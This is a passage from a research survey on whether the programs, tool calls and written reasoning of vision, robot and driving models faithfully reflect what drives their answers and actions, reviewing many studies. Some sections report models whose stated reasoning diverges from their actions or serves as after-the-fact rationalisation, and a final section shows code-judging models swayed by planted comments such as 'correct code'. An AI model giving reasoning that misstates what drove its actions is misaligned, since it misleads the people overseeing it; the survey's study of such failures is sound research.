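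The judge also scored how clearly each model's later reasoning used the edited picture. In 3D scenes, the loss from false pictures was 3.5 points where the reasoning had ignored the edited picture and 15.5 points where it had clearly used it. Flat diagrams and real-world photographs showed no such consistent pattern, so a reader can't generally tell from the reasoning how much a model depended on a picture.

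### Could the model have solved the problem without the tool?

Guo and colleagues studied whether tools let a model solve problems it otherwise could not. They tested Thyme and DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes that also writes code, on 15 benchmarks covering photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics. They compared each model with the same model forbidden to write code, and with a separate model trained, without tool calls, on some of the same questions as DeepEyesV2.

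Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two alternatives. For Thyme the figure was 96.0%, but this is weak evidence about tools, because most of the problems counted as "solved with tools" must have involved no tool call. Thyme called a tool on only 804 questions, while DeepEyesV2 called one on 28,144, nearly all of them.

The 93.2% is also based on giving the alternatives two chances at each problem, one of them with a different model. Guo and colleagues' figures for the individual benchmarks imply that DeepEyesV2 itself, with its tools off, missed about 15% of the problems it had solved with them. But on the questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, having tools did about as much harm as good, turning a wrong answer into a right one 9.3% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.4% of the time.

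Much of this movement may therefore be due to chance. On MathVision, a set of difficult mathematics problems, more than a quarter of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved were ones that neither alternative solved. Yet its accuracy was almost the same with tools (28.4%) as without them (28.5%). The tools seem to have made more difference on TreeBench, a set of questions about detailed scenes, where DeepEyesV2 scored 41.5% with them and 33.1% without. But the model trained without tools scored slightly higher on TreeBench, at 42.2%.

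Guo and colleagues also edited DeepEyesV2's finished runs, then had it answer. In one version they blanked out the code's result, and in the other they deleted the code but kept the result. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, accuracy was 88.1% with both code and result intact, 87.1% without the result and 80.2% without the code. Perhaps the code contained numbers that the model had already read from the chart. If so, writing the program was part of the reasoning, and running it added little.

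Their opening example is also about a glove's material. The model wrote and ran a short Python program before answering, but the program only loaded the original photograph and displayed it again. The model trained without tools answered correctly straight away. Someone who saw only that a tool call came before the answer could easily credit the tool.

### Using a crop and needing it

These designs can lead to different conclusions about the same run. Suppose a model zooms in on the glove and correctly answers rubber. If it also answers rubber without tools, Guo and colleagues' comparison counts the crop as unnecessary. But the model may still have based its answer on the crop, and it might have answered leather if the crop had shown a leather glove. See2Think's false pictures come closest to testing that. VEG compares the real crop with one that probably doesn't show the glove at all, so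 it detects whether the crop's content helped, but not whether a false crop would have misled the model.

Comparing results with and without a tool is most useful to someone deciding whether to pay for it. A reader judging whether the crop explains the answer needs to know what happened in that particular run, not just that the model could have answered without the crop.

All these results also depend heavily on the questions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualNeedle*, wrote 300 questions about tiny details in crowded pictures, such as the title of one book on a full shelf. In nearly all of them, the relevant detail takes up no more than 1% of the picture. They tested nine models, including some of the large commercial ones that *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* doesn't cover, with real crops and with black images in their place. Results for two of them were:

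| Accuracy (%) | V\*, real crops | V\*, black images | VisualNeedle, real crops | VisualNeedle, black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 84.3 | 56.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4 | 75.9 | 31.2 | 8.3 |

Without tools, Gemini scored 16.3% on VisualNeedle, so most of its correct answers there must have depended on the crops. On V\*, all nine models scored at least 75.9% even when the tools returned black images, because the original photograph was usually enough to answer the question. The low rates of effective use on V\* therefore partly reflect easy questions and don't show that models can't use crops when they need them.

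### Is the reward to blame?

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* suggests that the wasted calls come from reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. As Hou and colleagues also argued, a useless crop then gets the same reward as a useful one. Extra calls in a correct run don't reduce the reward either. The paper calls this explanation a hypothesis and says that testing it would require matched training runs that differ only in their rewards.

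Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, provide related evidence. They tested two models at 21 points during training, with and without a cropping tool, and divided the improvement into two parts:

```
change in accuracy with tools = change in accuracy without tools
                              + change in the gap between the two
```

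Most of the improvement also appeared without tools. Training changed the gap mainly by reducing the number of questions that the models got wrong only when they had tools. The models made limited progress in using crops to correct their own mistakes. We would expect this if the hypothesis were true, but Ma and colleagues didn't compare different rewards, so something else in the training could be responsible.

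The FaithEyes experiments did vary the reward, but they measured whether the crops were relevant, not whether they affected the answers. Zhao and colleagues' explanation, that too many training questions don't require zooming, is compatible with the hypothesis, since an outcome-only reward does the most damage when the model can earn it from the original photograph alone. But Mini-o3 used tools effectively much more often than DeepEyes, even though both started from the same Qwen2.5-VL model. Outcome-only training can't by itself explain that difference if both models were trained that way, as the hypothesis assumes.

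*Tool-to-Self* (2026) trains models to work without the tools. The model learns to predict what a tool would return, and training gradually withdraws the real tool. It then performs well on 13 benchmarks, much more efficiently than most models that call tools. But a reader can no longer check a real crop and has only the model's prediction of what it would have shown.

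## What do robot programs reveal, and do robots act on their stated reasoning?

A robot program calls some functions that find objects and others that move the arm, and the result is whatever happens on the table. The robot doesn't have to state an answer, so this removes the answer-reading step, which caused many of the failures with text and images. But it adds a physical step that can fail, since the arm may miss the block specified in the program.

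In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had Codex write such programs. The prompt lists the available functions and gives example instructions, each written as a comment above the code that carries it out. Codex then writes code for a new instruction in the same way.

### One instruction on a tabletop

In one of their examples, the instruction is to keep moving the red block to the right for as long as it is the leftmost block. With shorter variable names, the program is:

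```python
block = parse_obj("the left most block")
while block == "red block":
    target = get_pos(block) + [0.3, 0]
    put_first_on_second(block, target)
    block = parse_obj("the left most block")
```

`get_pos` uses an object detector to find an object's position in metres, and `put_first_on_second` picks up an object and puts it down somewhere else. `parse_obj` sends the phrase back to Codex, which writes a second program to work out which object it refers to:

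```python
names = ["red block", "blue block"]
positions = np.array([get_pos(name) for name in names])
ret_val = names[np.argmin(positions[:, 0])]
```

Suppose the table holds a red block, a blue block and two bowls. The log of a run might be:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `get_pos("red block")` | (−0.20, 0.10) |
| `get_pos("blue block")` | (0.05, −0.10) |
| `parse_obj("the left most block")` | "red block" |
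| `put_first_on_second("red block", (0.10, 0.10))` | The arm moves the block |
| `get_pos("red block")` | (0.09, 0.10) |
| `get_pos("blue block")` | (0.05, −0.10) |
| `parse_obj("the left most block")` | "blue block", so the loop ends |

A reader can see why the arm moved once and then stopped, that Codex took "toward the right" to mean 30 centimetres, and that the block landed a centimetre short. If the gripper had dropped the block straight away, the second reading would have shown it still on the left, and the program would have tried again.

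The second program is sometimes much less informative. For "sea-colored block", Codex wrote only `ret_val = 'blue block'`. Codex had already matched the description to an object before writing this line, so the program shows only the result.

### What the log leaves out

As with visual programs, the log doesn't show why the detector gave an object its label. Liang and colleagues attribute many of their real-world failures to inaccurate detections. Their detector found toy blocks more reliably when they called the blocks "square" rather than "block", which a reader would have no reason to expect from the program above.

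The program also reduces the robot's movement to one line. In the version for a real arm, `put_first_on_second` moves a suction gripper above the object, lowers it until it touches something and turns on the suction, then does much the same at the target. The log doesn't show the arm's path or whether the suction held. Fu and colleagues point out that a robot can reach for something outside its range without the software raising an error. The program above would detect this failure because it checks the positions again, but a program that moved the block once and finished would not.

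Some robot programs also include explanations. In another example, a robot moves left until it detects a banana, and a user then asks why it stopped. Codex wrote this line:

```python
robot.say("I stopped moving because I saw a banana.")
```

The explanation fits the earlier code, whose loop ends when `detect_object("banana")` returns true. But Codex wrote it as fixed text, with the earlier instructions and code in its prompt and apparently no record of the run. It would presumably have written the same sentence if the detector had mistaken a yellow cup for a banana, or if someone had pressed the emergency stop. Although the loop helped control the robot, the spoken sentence is an ordinary after-the-fact explanation included in a program.

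Liang and colleagues call their programs interpretable because they are code, which people can easily modify and reuse. That is a claim about inspectability, and a fair one. The programs also worked well. In simulation, on instructions and objects that were both new, they completed 80% of multi-step tasks and 62% of tasks that needed precise positions. CLIPort, a network trained to go directly from images and instructions to movements, completed almost none. (The simulation used a scripted detector, so these figures leave out most of the detection errors that a real robot would face.)

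### Checks inside the plan

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) has the language model add checks to its plans. For instance, before a simulated household robot grabs some salmon, the plan checks whether the robot is close to the salmon and gives a step to take if it isn't.

The simulator supplies facts about the salmon as text, and the language model, rather than Python, decides whether each assertion holds, much as the model fills in undefined functions in Chain of Code. The log can therefore show that a check passed when it should have failed.

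With GPT-3, the robot completed 34% of its tasks. This fell to 28% without the checks, 30% without the comments that describe each group of steps, and 18% without either. With Codex, 90% of the actions in the plans were possible to carry out, but only 40% of the tasks succeeded. A plan can clearly run almost perfectly and still fail. (The scoring was strict, because it accepted only one final arrangement of the objects for each task.)

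Singh and colleagues also ran plans on a real robot arm, without the checks because they couldn't track the state of the table reliably. Seven of nine runs succeeded. In one failure, the plan was right but the gripper failed. In the other, the robot had to put bottles in a box, and "the model" mistook a soup can for a bottle. Singh and colleagues don't specify whether they mean the object detector or the language model. The detector gives the language model a list of objects, so that list would show whether the detector mislabeled the can or the language model chose it despite a correct label.

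### Recent systems

In newer systems, the model writes code, observes the result and revises the code. *CaP-X* (2026) provides a benchmark for such agents and its own agent, which approaches human reliability on several tasks without extra training. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model on a single workstation writes some of its own code for perception and control. This could make a robot's perception easier to inspect. If the code finds a block by its colour, for example, a reader can see which colours it accepts, whereas a neural detector gives only a label. But the agent may rewrite that code several times, so the reader needs to know which version was running when the arm moved.

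The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) identifies the link between code and the physical world as the main bottleneck. Code consists of discrete symbols, while movement is continuous and depends on factors such as calibration and contact.

Direct tests of faithfulness seem to be scarce for robot programs. This work mainly reports success rates, and none of it centres on such a test, though such tests may exist elsewhere. Changing a position in the log and rerunning the program would reveal little about the execution step, because Python will always pass on the new position. Testing the program-writing step would be more useful, for example by suggesting a wrong object to the model and checking whether the code shows any sign of the suggestion.

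### When the plan only accompanies the movement

Researchers have done more direct tests on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Some of these models first write a plan in prose. The same network then produces the movements:

```
plan   ~ model(image, previous plan, instruction)
action ~ model(image, plan, instruction)
```

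(The symbol ~ means that the model samples the output, so it can differ each time.) Deleting the `put_first_on_second` line from a program guarantees that the arm will stay still, because software executes the program directly. Deleting a sentence from a prose plan may change nothing, because the network still has the image and the instruction, and the prose influences the movement only as far as the network has learned to use it.

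A robot model's written reasoning can have a large influence on its actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a model called DeepThinkVLA corrupted instructions, which made it fail more often. When they replaced its reasoning with what it had written for the correct instruction, its success rate recovered by 47.8 percentage points. In these tasks, the robot could work out what to do only from the language. Across a wider set of 40 tasks, corrupting the reasoning lowered success mostly on tasks of this kind, presumably because the robot could infer the goal from the picture in the others.

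*Fast ECoT* (2025) adapts Lanham and colleagues' test of cutting a chain of thought short. It forces a robot model to act after only part of its reasoning and measures how far that movement is from the one it makes after the full reasoning. When the model had written no reasoning, its movement was already fairly close to the final one, so its dependence on the reasoning was notably low by this measure. A likely reason is that the model began as OpenVLA, which acts without writing any reasoning.

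### "Do What You Say"

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that write a correct plan and then do something else. One robot had to put a can of alphabet soup and some butter in a basket. It wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, then grasped the cream cheese. On the ten tasks in the paper's smallest training set, the written plans were always right, so the failures came from the movements.

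They define the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the movements that follow. This differs from faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense because it doesn't depend on whether the plan caused the movements. A robot that follows its plan but drops the soup has a gap, while a robot that ignores its plan and picks up the soup because of the picture has none.

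Training doesn't directly make a robot's movements match its written plan. Wu and colleagues trained an existing model, π0, on demonstrations with written plans, giving equal weight to predicting the plan and the movements. As in Hu and colleagues' visual program distillation, neither part of the training checks whether the output matches the text.

They therefore added a check that runs while the robot is working. After the model writes the next step of its plan, it proposes ten sequences of movements. A simulator runs each one until the model is ready to write a new step. GPT-4o then receives the step, a picture from the start of the task and pictures of the result, and judges whether the step has succeeded. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

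| Tasks completed (%) | No written plan | Written plan | Written plan and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| Rephrased instructions | 73 | 86 | 95 |
| New combinations of learned skills | 16 | 38 | 53 |
| New background and camera angle | 28 | 25 | 45 |

These figures are for the largest training set. With the smallest, the check made no real difference on new combinations of skills (16% with it, 18% without), probably because few of the ten proposals were good.

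It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the plan itself rather than from making ten attempts and having GPT-4o choose. A useful control would have GPT-4o judge the same ten outcomes against the original instruction. A rival method that drew several candidates and scored them without a written plan did much worse on new combinations (16%), but it also used a different model, one that doesn't write plans.

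With the check, the plan can affect the robot's movement even if the network ignores it. If someone replaced "soup" with "butter" in the written step, GPT-4o should reject every sequence that ended with the soup in the gripper. However, GPT-4o judges the outcome only against the plan, so if the plan is wrong, the check helps the robot carry it out anyway.

All the experiments were in simulation, and the check predicted each outcome using exact copies of the simulated scene. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and its predictions would sometimes be wrong. GPT-4o also had trouble recognizing partly hidden objects and judging whether the gripper was holding an object.

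### Why agreement isn't enough

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement between reasoning and action is necessary but not sufficient for the reasoning to be faithful. Suppose a self-driving car writes that a pedestrian is crossing, so it should slow down, and then slows down. The text and the action agree even if there is no pedestrian and the car is really responding to a red light that it doesn't mention. In that case, the text is a poor guide to what the car will do next.

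They first compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, on 200 scenes. The version with additional reinforcement learning often planned more accurate paths even when its reasoning hadn't improved or had got worse, so better driving is not good evidence of better reasoning.

They then trained a driving model of their own to reason in fixed stages:

```
image -> scene description -> justification -> decision -> planned path
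```

For example, the model might describe a fallen tree in its lane and a clear lane beside it, explain that it can go round the tree, decide to change lanes, and plot the path. A second model, called Pinocchio, acts as a critic. It checks the four links in this chain, and also whether the path fits the justification directly. For each check, it estimates the probability that the two parts are consistent. The driving model's reward is:

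```
reward = - path error + sum of log(probability) over the five checks + format
```

One low score can dominate the sum. If four checks score 0.9 and one scores 0.01, the logarithms add up to about −5.0, compared with about −1.8 if all five score 0.7. A model that invents a pedestrian therefore can't easily make up for the low score by reasoning well from that invention.

Pinocchio learned from 40,000 examples that Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled. Some of the examples contained deliberate inconsistencies. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of a sample, depending on the check. The next table gives Pinocchio's accuracy and the share of driving plans that passed each check on about 20,000 German scenes, with Gemini as the judge. One baseline was rewarded only for accurate paths, and the other for resembling a reference answer.

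| Check (%) | Pinocchio's accuracy | Path reward | Reference reward | Pinocchio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits image | 81 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Justification fits scene | 78 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Decision fits justification | 94 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Path fits decision | 88 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Path fits justification | 90 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| Overall | 87 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |

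Pinocchio helped most with the links between the stated reasoning and the planned path. It improved scene descriptions less than the reference answers did, and the critic is also weaker in that area. The planned paths were slightly less accurate than with the path reward alone. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the results, so this test measures something close to what the training rewarded, as did the test of CodeV's crops.

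Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass all five checks and still compute its path in some other way, with the text as a rationalisation. They also argue that any model whose text really determines its path must pass, which seems doubtful. A car might overlook a cyclist, write that the road is clear and speed up because of what it wrote. Its description would fail the first check, yet the text would faithfully explain why it sped up, just as a program with ten eggs in a dozen faithfully explains its wrong answer. The checks measure the truth and coherence of the reasoning, which are desirable in a car but different from faithfulness.

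Another baseline in the same paper rewarded faithfulness more directly. Its reward was higher when the model's path was more probable after its own reasoning than after reasoning for a different manoeuvre. With this reward, the model passed all the checks 43.9% of the time, hardly more than with the path reward alone. Either the reward didn't make the path depend on the reasoning, or that dependence does little to make the reasoning coherent.

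### Adding a hazard to the road

The last experiment alters the road images and compares the models' text and paths, much as Turpin and colleagues compared answers with and without a cue. Gemini added a hazard, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or a car coming the wrong way, to 66 road scenes. It then judged whether each model responded appropriately in its text and its path, and whether the two were consistent with each other and with the hazard.

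| Appropriate response (%) | Text | Path | Consistent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio reward | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Path reward | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

In one scene with an added cyclist, the model trained with the path reward wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield and then steered without braking. The model trained with Pinocchio planned to brake.

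The paper describes the overall result as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo. The ratio is right, but it amounts to about five scenes compared with three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All three models failed on more than 90% of the scenes. The test scored only planned paths, so no car moved.

With Pinocchio, the planned path responded appropriately in 21 scenes but the text in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the path changed in a sensible direction although the text hadn't properly identified the hazard. Some of those changes may be chance variation between two runs. In the other scenes, something in the picture would have affected the car's path, and a reader of its reasoning wouldn't have learned what it was.

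### What carries over to programs

Both main studies tested reasoning in prose, so their percentages don't measure how often a robot program misleads its reader. The cream cheese failure also has a different explanation in a program. If the code calls for the soup and the arm picks up the cream cheese, Python still ran the code as written, so either the detector labelled the wrong object or the arm went to the wrong place. The logged positions may show which.

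The definition in *Do What You Say* applies to robot programs almost unchanged, because it compares a plan with an outcome. In Singh and colleagues' gripper failure, software executed the plan as written, but the outcome didn't match the plan. A picture taken after each function call could reveal this mismatch, and the assertions in ProgPrompt are an early attempt at this kind of check.

The first of Pinocchio's five checks matters just as much for programs, because the list of detected objects has to match the picture. Executing the program largely ensures that the movement follows from the decision, but only down to the function call. Most programs have no real counterpart to the justification. When a program does give reasons, as in the line about the banana, they need the same tests as any other prose.

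The distinction between the two kinds of plan also depends on what the functions contain. Liang and colleagues mention CLIPort, a neural network that takes both the camera image and the words as input, as one way to implement `put_first_on_second`. With CLIPort, Python would still pass on "red block" unchanged, but whether the arm went to the red block would depend on how much those words influenced the network's output.

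## Do executable steps help people and automatic checkers find errors?

A program that faithfully explains a wrong answer helps only a reader who notices the mistake. Some readers are more likely to notice it than others, and how the program presents its steps also matters. Experiments on readers seem to be much rarer than experiments on models.

### Students looking for planted errors

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 undergraduates check solutions to GSM8K problems. Each student saw ten solutions in a single format, judged whether each was correct and, if not, named the wrong step. Nine of the ten contained a planted error.

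One group read static prose. The other three groups had interactive versions, which put the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution and gave each variable its own colour. The first interactive version showed prose one step at a time. The second showed lines of pseudocode with a panel of current values, and the third showed a graph with operations linking the values.

One of the problems asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. A program with a mistake in its units could be:

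```python
width  = 10 * 6                # 60 inches
length = 20 * 6                # 120 inches
area   = width * length / 12   # 600 square feet
```

The last line should divide by 144, the number of square inches in a square foot, which gives 50.

| | Static prose | Interactive prose | Interactive program | Interactive graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly (%) | 73.5 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
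| Wrong step identified (%) | 66.1 | 79.3 | 80.1 | 85.2 |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

All three interactive groups found errors more reliably than the group with static prose. The differences in time could be due to chance, and so could the differences in accuracy among the interactive formats, where the program beat interactive prose by only 1.9 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the colours, the summary and the layout, which all three shared. The study didn't include a group with a static program, which would have shown what code adds by itself.

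The second row of the table is better evidence than the first. A student who called every solution wrong without reading any of them would have scored 90%, more than any group's average, but couldn't have named the wrong steps. Each student also saw only one correct solution, so the study can't tell us much about how often people reject a sound program. (The paper gives the same test statistic and p-value for accuracy, for finding the step and for time. That is probably a copying mistake in at least two places.)

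The study also used the program format only to display solutions. A language model converted annotated solutions into pseudocode, and the planted errors included wrong arithmetic, which Python would have prevented. The students could step through the lines, but the study didn't test what people gain from changing the 12 to 144 and rerunning the program, which is arguably the main advantage of code over prose.

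Students rated the program format the most engaging. But only 57% rated its step-by-step presentation neutrally or positively, compared with 82% for interactive prose and 97% for the graph. This may be because the program version, unlike the other two, didn't show one step at a time. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that code took more effort for students who weren't used to it. Comparing students with and without programming experience would help test that explanation.

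The solutions had four to seven steps because the researchers worried that longer ones would overburden the students. Many programs and traces in real use are much longer, and these results don't show whether people could still find errors in them.

### Rewording a request after reading the record

VisProg's web pages show each step along with what its module returned. Gupta and Kembhavi read these pages for about 100 examples from each of four tasks and noted where each failure began. On every task except GQA, a single module was the main source of errors. On NLVR2, for instance, they estimated that a better question-answering module could improve performance by up to 24%.

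The next test was whether the pages could help a user get better results without changing the system. In one task, the system labeled people or objects in a photograph using general knowledge. A module called `List` asked GPT-3 for possible names, and another model matched them to faces or objects. A request about the "CEO of IBM" could fail because `List` returned the wrong names, and asking for the "most recent CEO of IBM" gave GPT-3 a more precise question. In another case, the detector did better when the request mentioned a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item".

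After the researchers changed a few words in the requests, the F1 score for labelling rose from 63.7 to 75.7 out of 100, and accuracy on image editing rose from 59.8% to 66.4%, or seven more successes out of 107. These gains are useful, but the researchers scored the new wording on the same requests whose failures they had just studied. They also had no comparison group that reworded requests after seeing only the wrong result. Someone who saw a former chief executive's name on a photograph might well have thought to add "most recent" without a record of the steps.

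The record probably helps more when a wrong result could have several causes. A label could be missing because the detector overlooked a face or because `List` left out a name, and each error requires a different change to the request. To choose the change, the reader needs to know which module failed, but not why it failed.

### Can a reader check each step separately?

VisProg's software gives each module only the inputs listed in the program, so a reader can more easily find a faulty module by checking whether its output is reasonable given those inputs. When a language model imitates execution, as in FLARE, it can use anything it has already read or written, not just the listed inputs.

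Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, developed a way to test for this. In their method, Program Trace Prompting, the prompt describes a set of Python functions, including the types of their inputs and outputs, and shows example traces. It contains no code for the functions, and for most tasks such code couldn't exist. The model writes a trace for a new question in the same format. For a question about whether the footballer Santi Cazorla could plausibly have scored a touchdown, the trace looks roughly like this:

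```
sport_for("Santi Cazorla")                  -> "soccer"
sport_for("scored a touchdown")             -> "NFL or rugby"
consistent_sports("soccer", "NFL or rugby") -> False
```

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a strong model, averaged 86.4% accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard with traces and 85.5% with prose, but several smaller models did considerably worse with traces. Software could match 99.3% of the function calls to their results, so an automatic checker can at least separate the steps reliably.

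Cohen and Cohen read every trace that led to a wrong answer in a sample of 30 questions per task. In 78% of these traces, they found a step whose output was wrong for its inputs, such as `sport_for` returning "rugby" for Cazorla. In the other 22%, each step looked right on its own, but the steps were inconsistent with each other. For example, `sport_for` might return "soccer" while the next step receives "rugby". Real Python would pass the value on correctly, but a model writing a trace has to copy it and can make a mistake.

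Even careful annotators found the second kind of error hard to detect. Most of these errors came from three tasks, and they were more common where the sequence of steps varied a lot from question to question (a correlation of 0.51). The number of steps had hardly any correlation with these errors (0.04). Longer traces are still more work for a person to check, and those for sorting a list of words averaged 48 steps.

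### Steps that use more than their inputs

A step is "modular", in Cohen and Cohen's terms, if its output depends only on its name and stated inputs:

```
P(output | step, stated inputs) = P(output | everything written so far)
```

To test whether a step is modular, the model is made to carry it out separately, without the original question or the rest of the trace. The new output replaces the old one in the trace, and the model finishes from there. If the step was modular, the finished traces should be similar to the originals in accuracy, number of steps and order of steps. Restarting can itself change what the model writes, so as a control, some traces are cut at the same point and the model continues them with nothing replaced.

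In the first test, the researchers deliberately broke a step by removing the first input from `consistent_sports`, so that it received "NFL or rugby" with nothing to compare it to. Accuracy was still 98.4%, compared with 97.4% for the intact version, so the model was evidently getting the missing sport from earlier in the trace.

When the broken step was forced to use only its stated input, its output matched the original just 56.8% of the time, but 97.4% of the final answers were still correct. The model often added a second call to `consistent_sports` later in the trace, where it could again read both sports, and this call gave the right result. The only visible sign was that the average trace grew from 4.30 steps to 4.65. A test that checks only whether the answers change, as many intervention tests on chains of thought do, would have missed the problem.

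The test found clear evidence of hidden inputs in only two of about 25 ordinary steps from twelve language tasks, and both were in a task about translation errors. It also found one clear case among seven steps from more algorithmic tasks, but several others were ambiguous because the control changed the traces too. These results are fairly encouraging for checking such traces step by step. However, the samples were small, and failing to detect a hidden input doesn't prove there isn't one, as Cohen and Cohen acknowledge.

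Ordinary Python functions normally pass this test because they receive only what the program passes to them. The test would be more useful for lines whose results a model supplies in Chain of Code, such as a check of whether a pepper is a fruit.

### Which answers are worth checking?

Few people will read every program, so it would help to know which answers are likely to be wrong. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, compared the calibration of PAL and prose reasoning. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the level of agreement among them as the confidence. They then grouped the answers by confidence and calculated:

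```
calibration error = sum over groups of
    (share of answers in group) * |accuracy - average confidence|
```

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 but only 80% of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.5 and half of them are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

With two OpenAI models, programs had a lower calibration error than prose on all five datasets. The largest drop was on a counting task, where GPT-3.5's error fell from 0.38 to 0.03. With two Llama 2 models, programs did better in only five of ten comparisons. Higher accuracy can reduce calibration error, so Kabra and colleagues also estimated the effect of programs after allowing for accuracy. Programs still reduced the error for the OpenAI models but had no clear effect for the Llama models. All four models are old, so these results may not hold for current ones.

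Kabra and colleagues think programs help because they vary less than prose. Nearly every program sets some variables, does a calculation and returns a result, so the ten attempts tend to agree when the model can solve the problem. But when the programs vary too little, agreement is no longer a good sign that the answer is right. At the lowest randomness setting, the larger Llama model wrote almost the same program ten times on GSM8K, and only 58% of its answers were right. Its calibration error with programs was 0.257, up from 0.036 at a moderate setting.

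Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the programs share. If every program put ten eggs in a dozen, they would all give the same wrong answer and the confidence score would be as high as possible. The score can help a reader decide which programs to check first, but a high score is a weak reason to skip one when the model could be making the same mistake in every program.

### When another model reads the code

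Python can check whether a program runs, but not whether it answers the question. Many systems use another language model to judge that, as PIPS does for some of its checks. The judge should ignore anything that doesn't affect what the code does.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this with programs that people had written for beginners' programming contests. In each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems with one correct and one faulty solution each. They changed the appearance of the code without changing its behaviour and asked models whether it was correct. The results for GPT-4o on Python were:

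| Change to the code | Right about correct code (%) | Right about faulty code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 63.1 |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2 | 51.0 |
| Comment implying that a beginner wrote it | 79.6 | 71.0 |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5 | 82.5 |
| Variables renamed with 24 random letters | 87.3 | 55.4 |
| One extra function that the program never uses | 77.7 | 67.2 |

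GPT-4o missed more than a third of the faulty programs even when they were unchanged. Adding the comment "correct code" made it accept more programs, both correct and faulty, while comments about a different task made it reject more of both. Its higher score on faulty code with comments about a different task therefore doesn't mean it got better at finding faults. The average of the two columns changes by less than three points in every row, so overall accuracy would hide most of these effects.

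All the models tested as judges were susceptible, and larger ones weren't consistently more resistant. For example, comments describing the wrong task affected GPT-4o more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The study didn't cover layout, such as indentation and spacing.

Longer code can also make a judge more lenient. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across the models, but adding eight, which made the code more than five times as long, lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on faulty Python programs from 63.5% to 46.7%. This is a concern for the long programs that agents write, although software can find and remove many unused functions before the judge reads the code.

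Random variable names made most model judges more willing to accept a program, perhaps because the names looked sophisticated. They probably affect people differently, since Moon and colleagues suggest that people would find such code harder to understand. A person and a model might therefore disagree about which version of the same program is more trustworthy.

Moon and colleagues also told Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. This roughly halved the average effect of the changes on faulty code, from 8.4 points to 4.1, but lowered Gemini's accuracy on unchanged code from 71.6% to 66.8%. Gemini apparently predicted the test results itself. Running the tests in Python would prevent comments in the code from affecting those results, though Gemini could still write tests for the wrong task.

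Deleting the comments before a model reads the code would remove the strongest of these influences. But people who can't read code need the comments to follow a program, and they are the readers a wrong comment can most easily mislead. In the bathroom program, a comment saying "convert square inches to square feet" above the last line would sound right to them, and they couldn't tell that the line divides by the wrong number.
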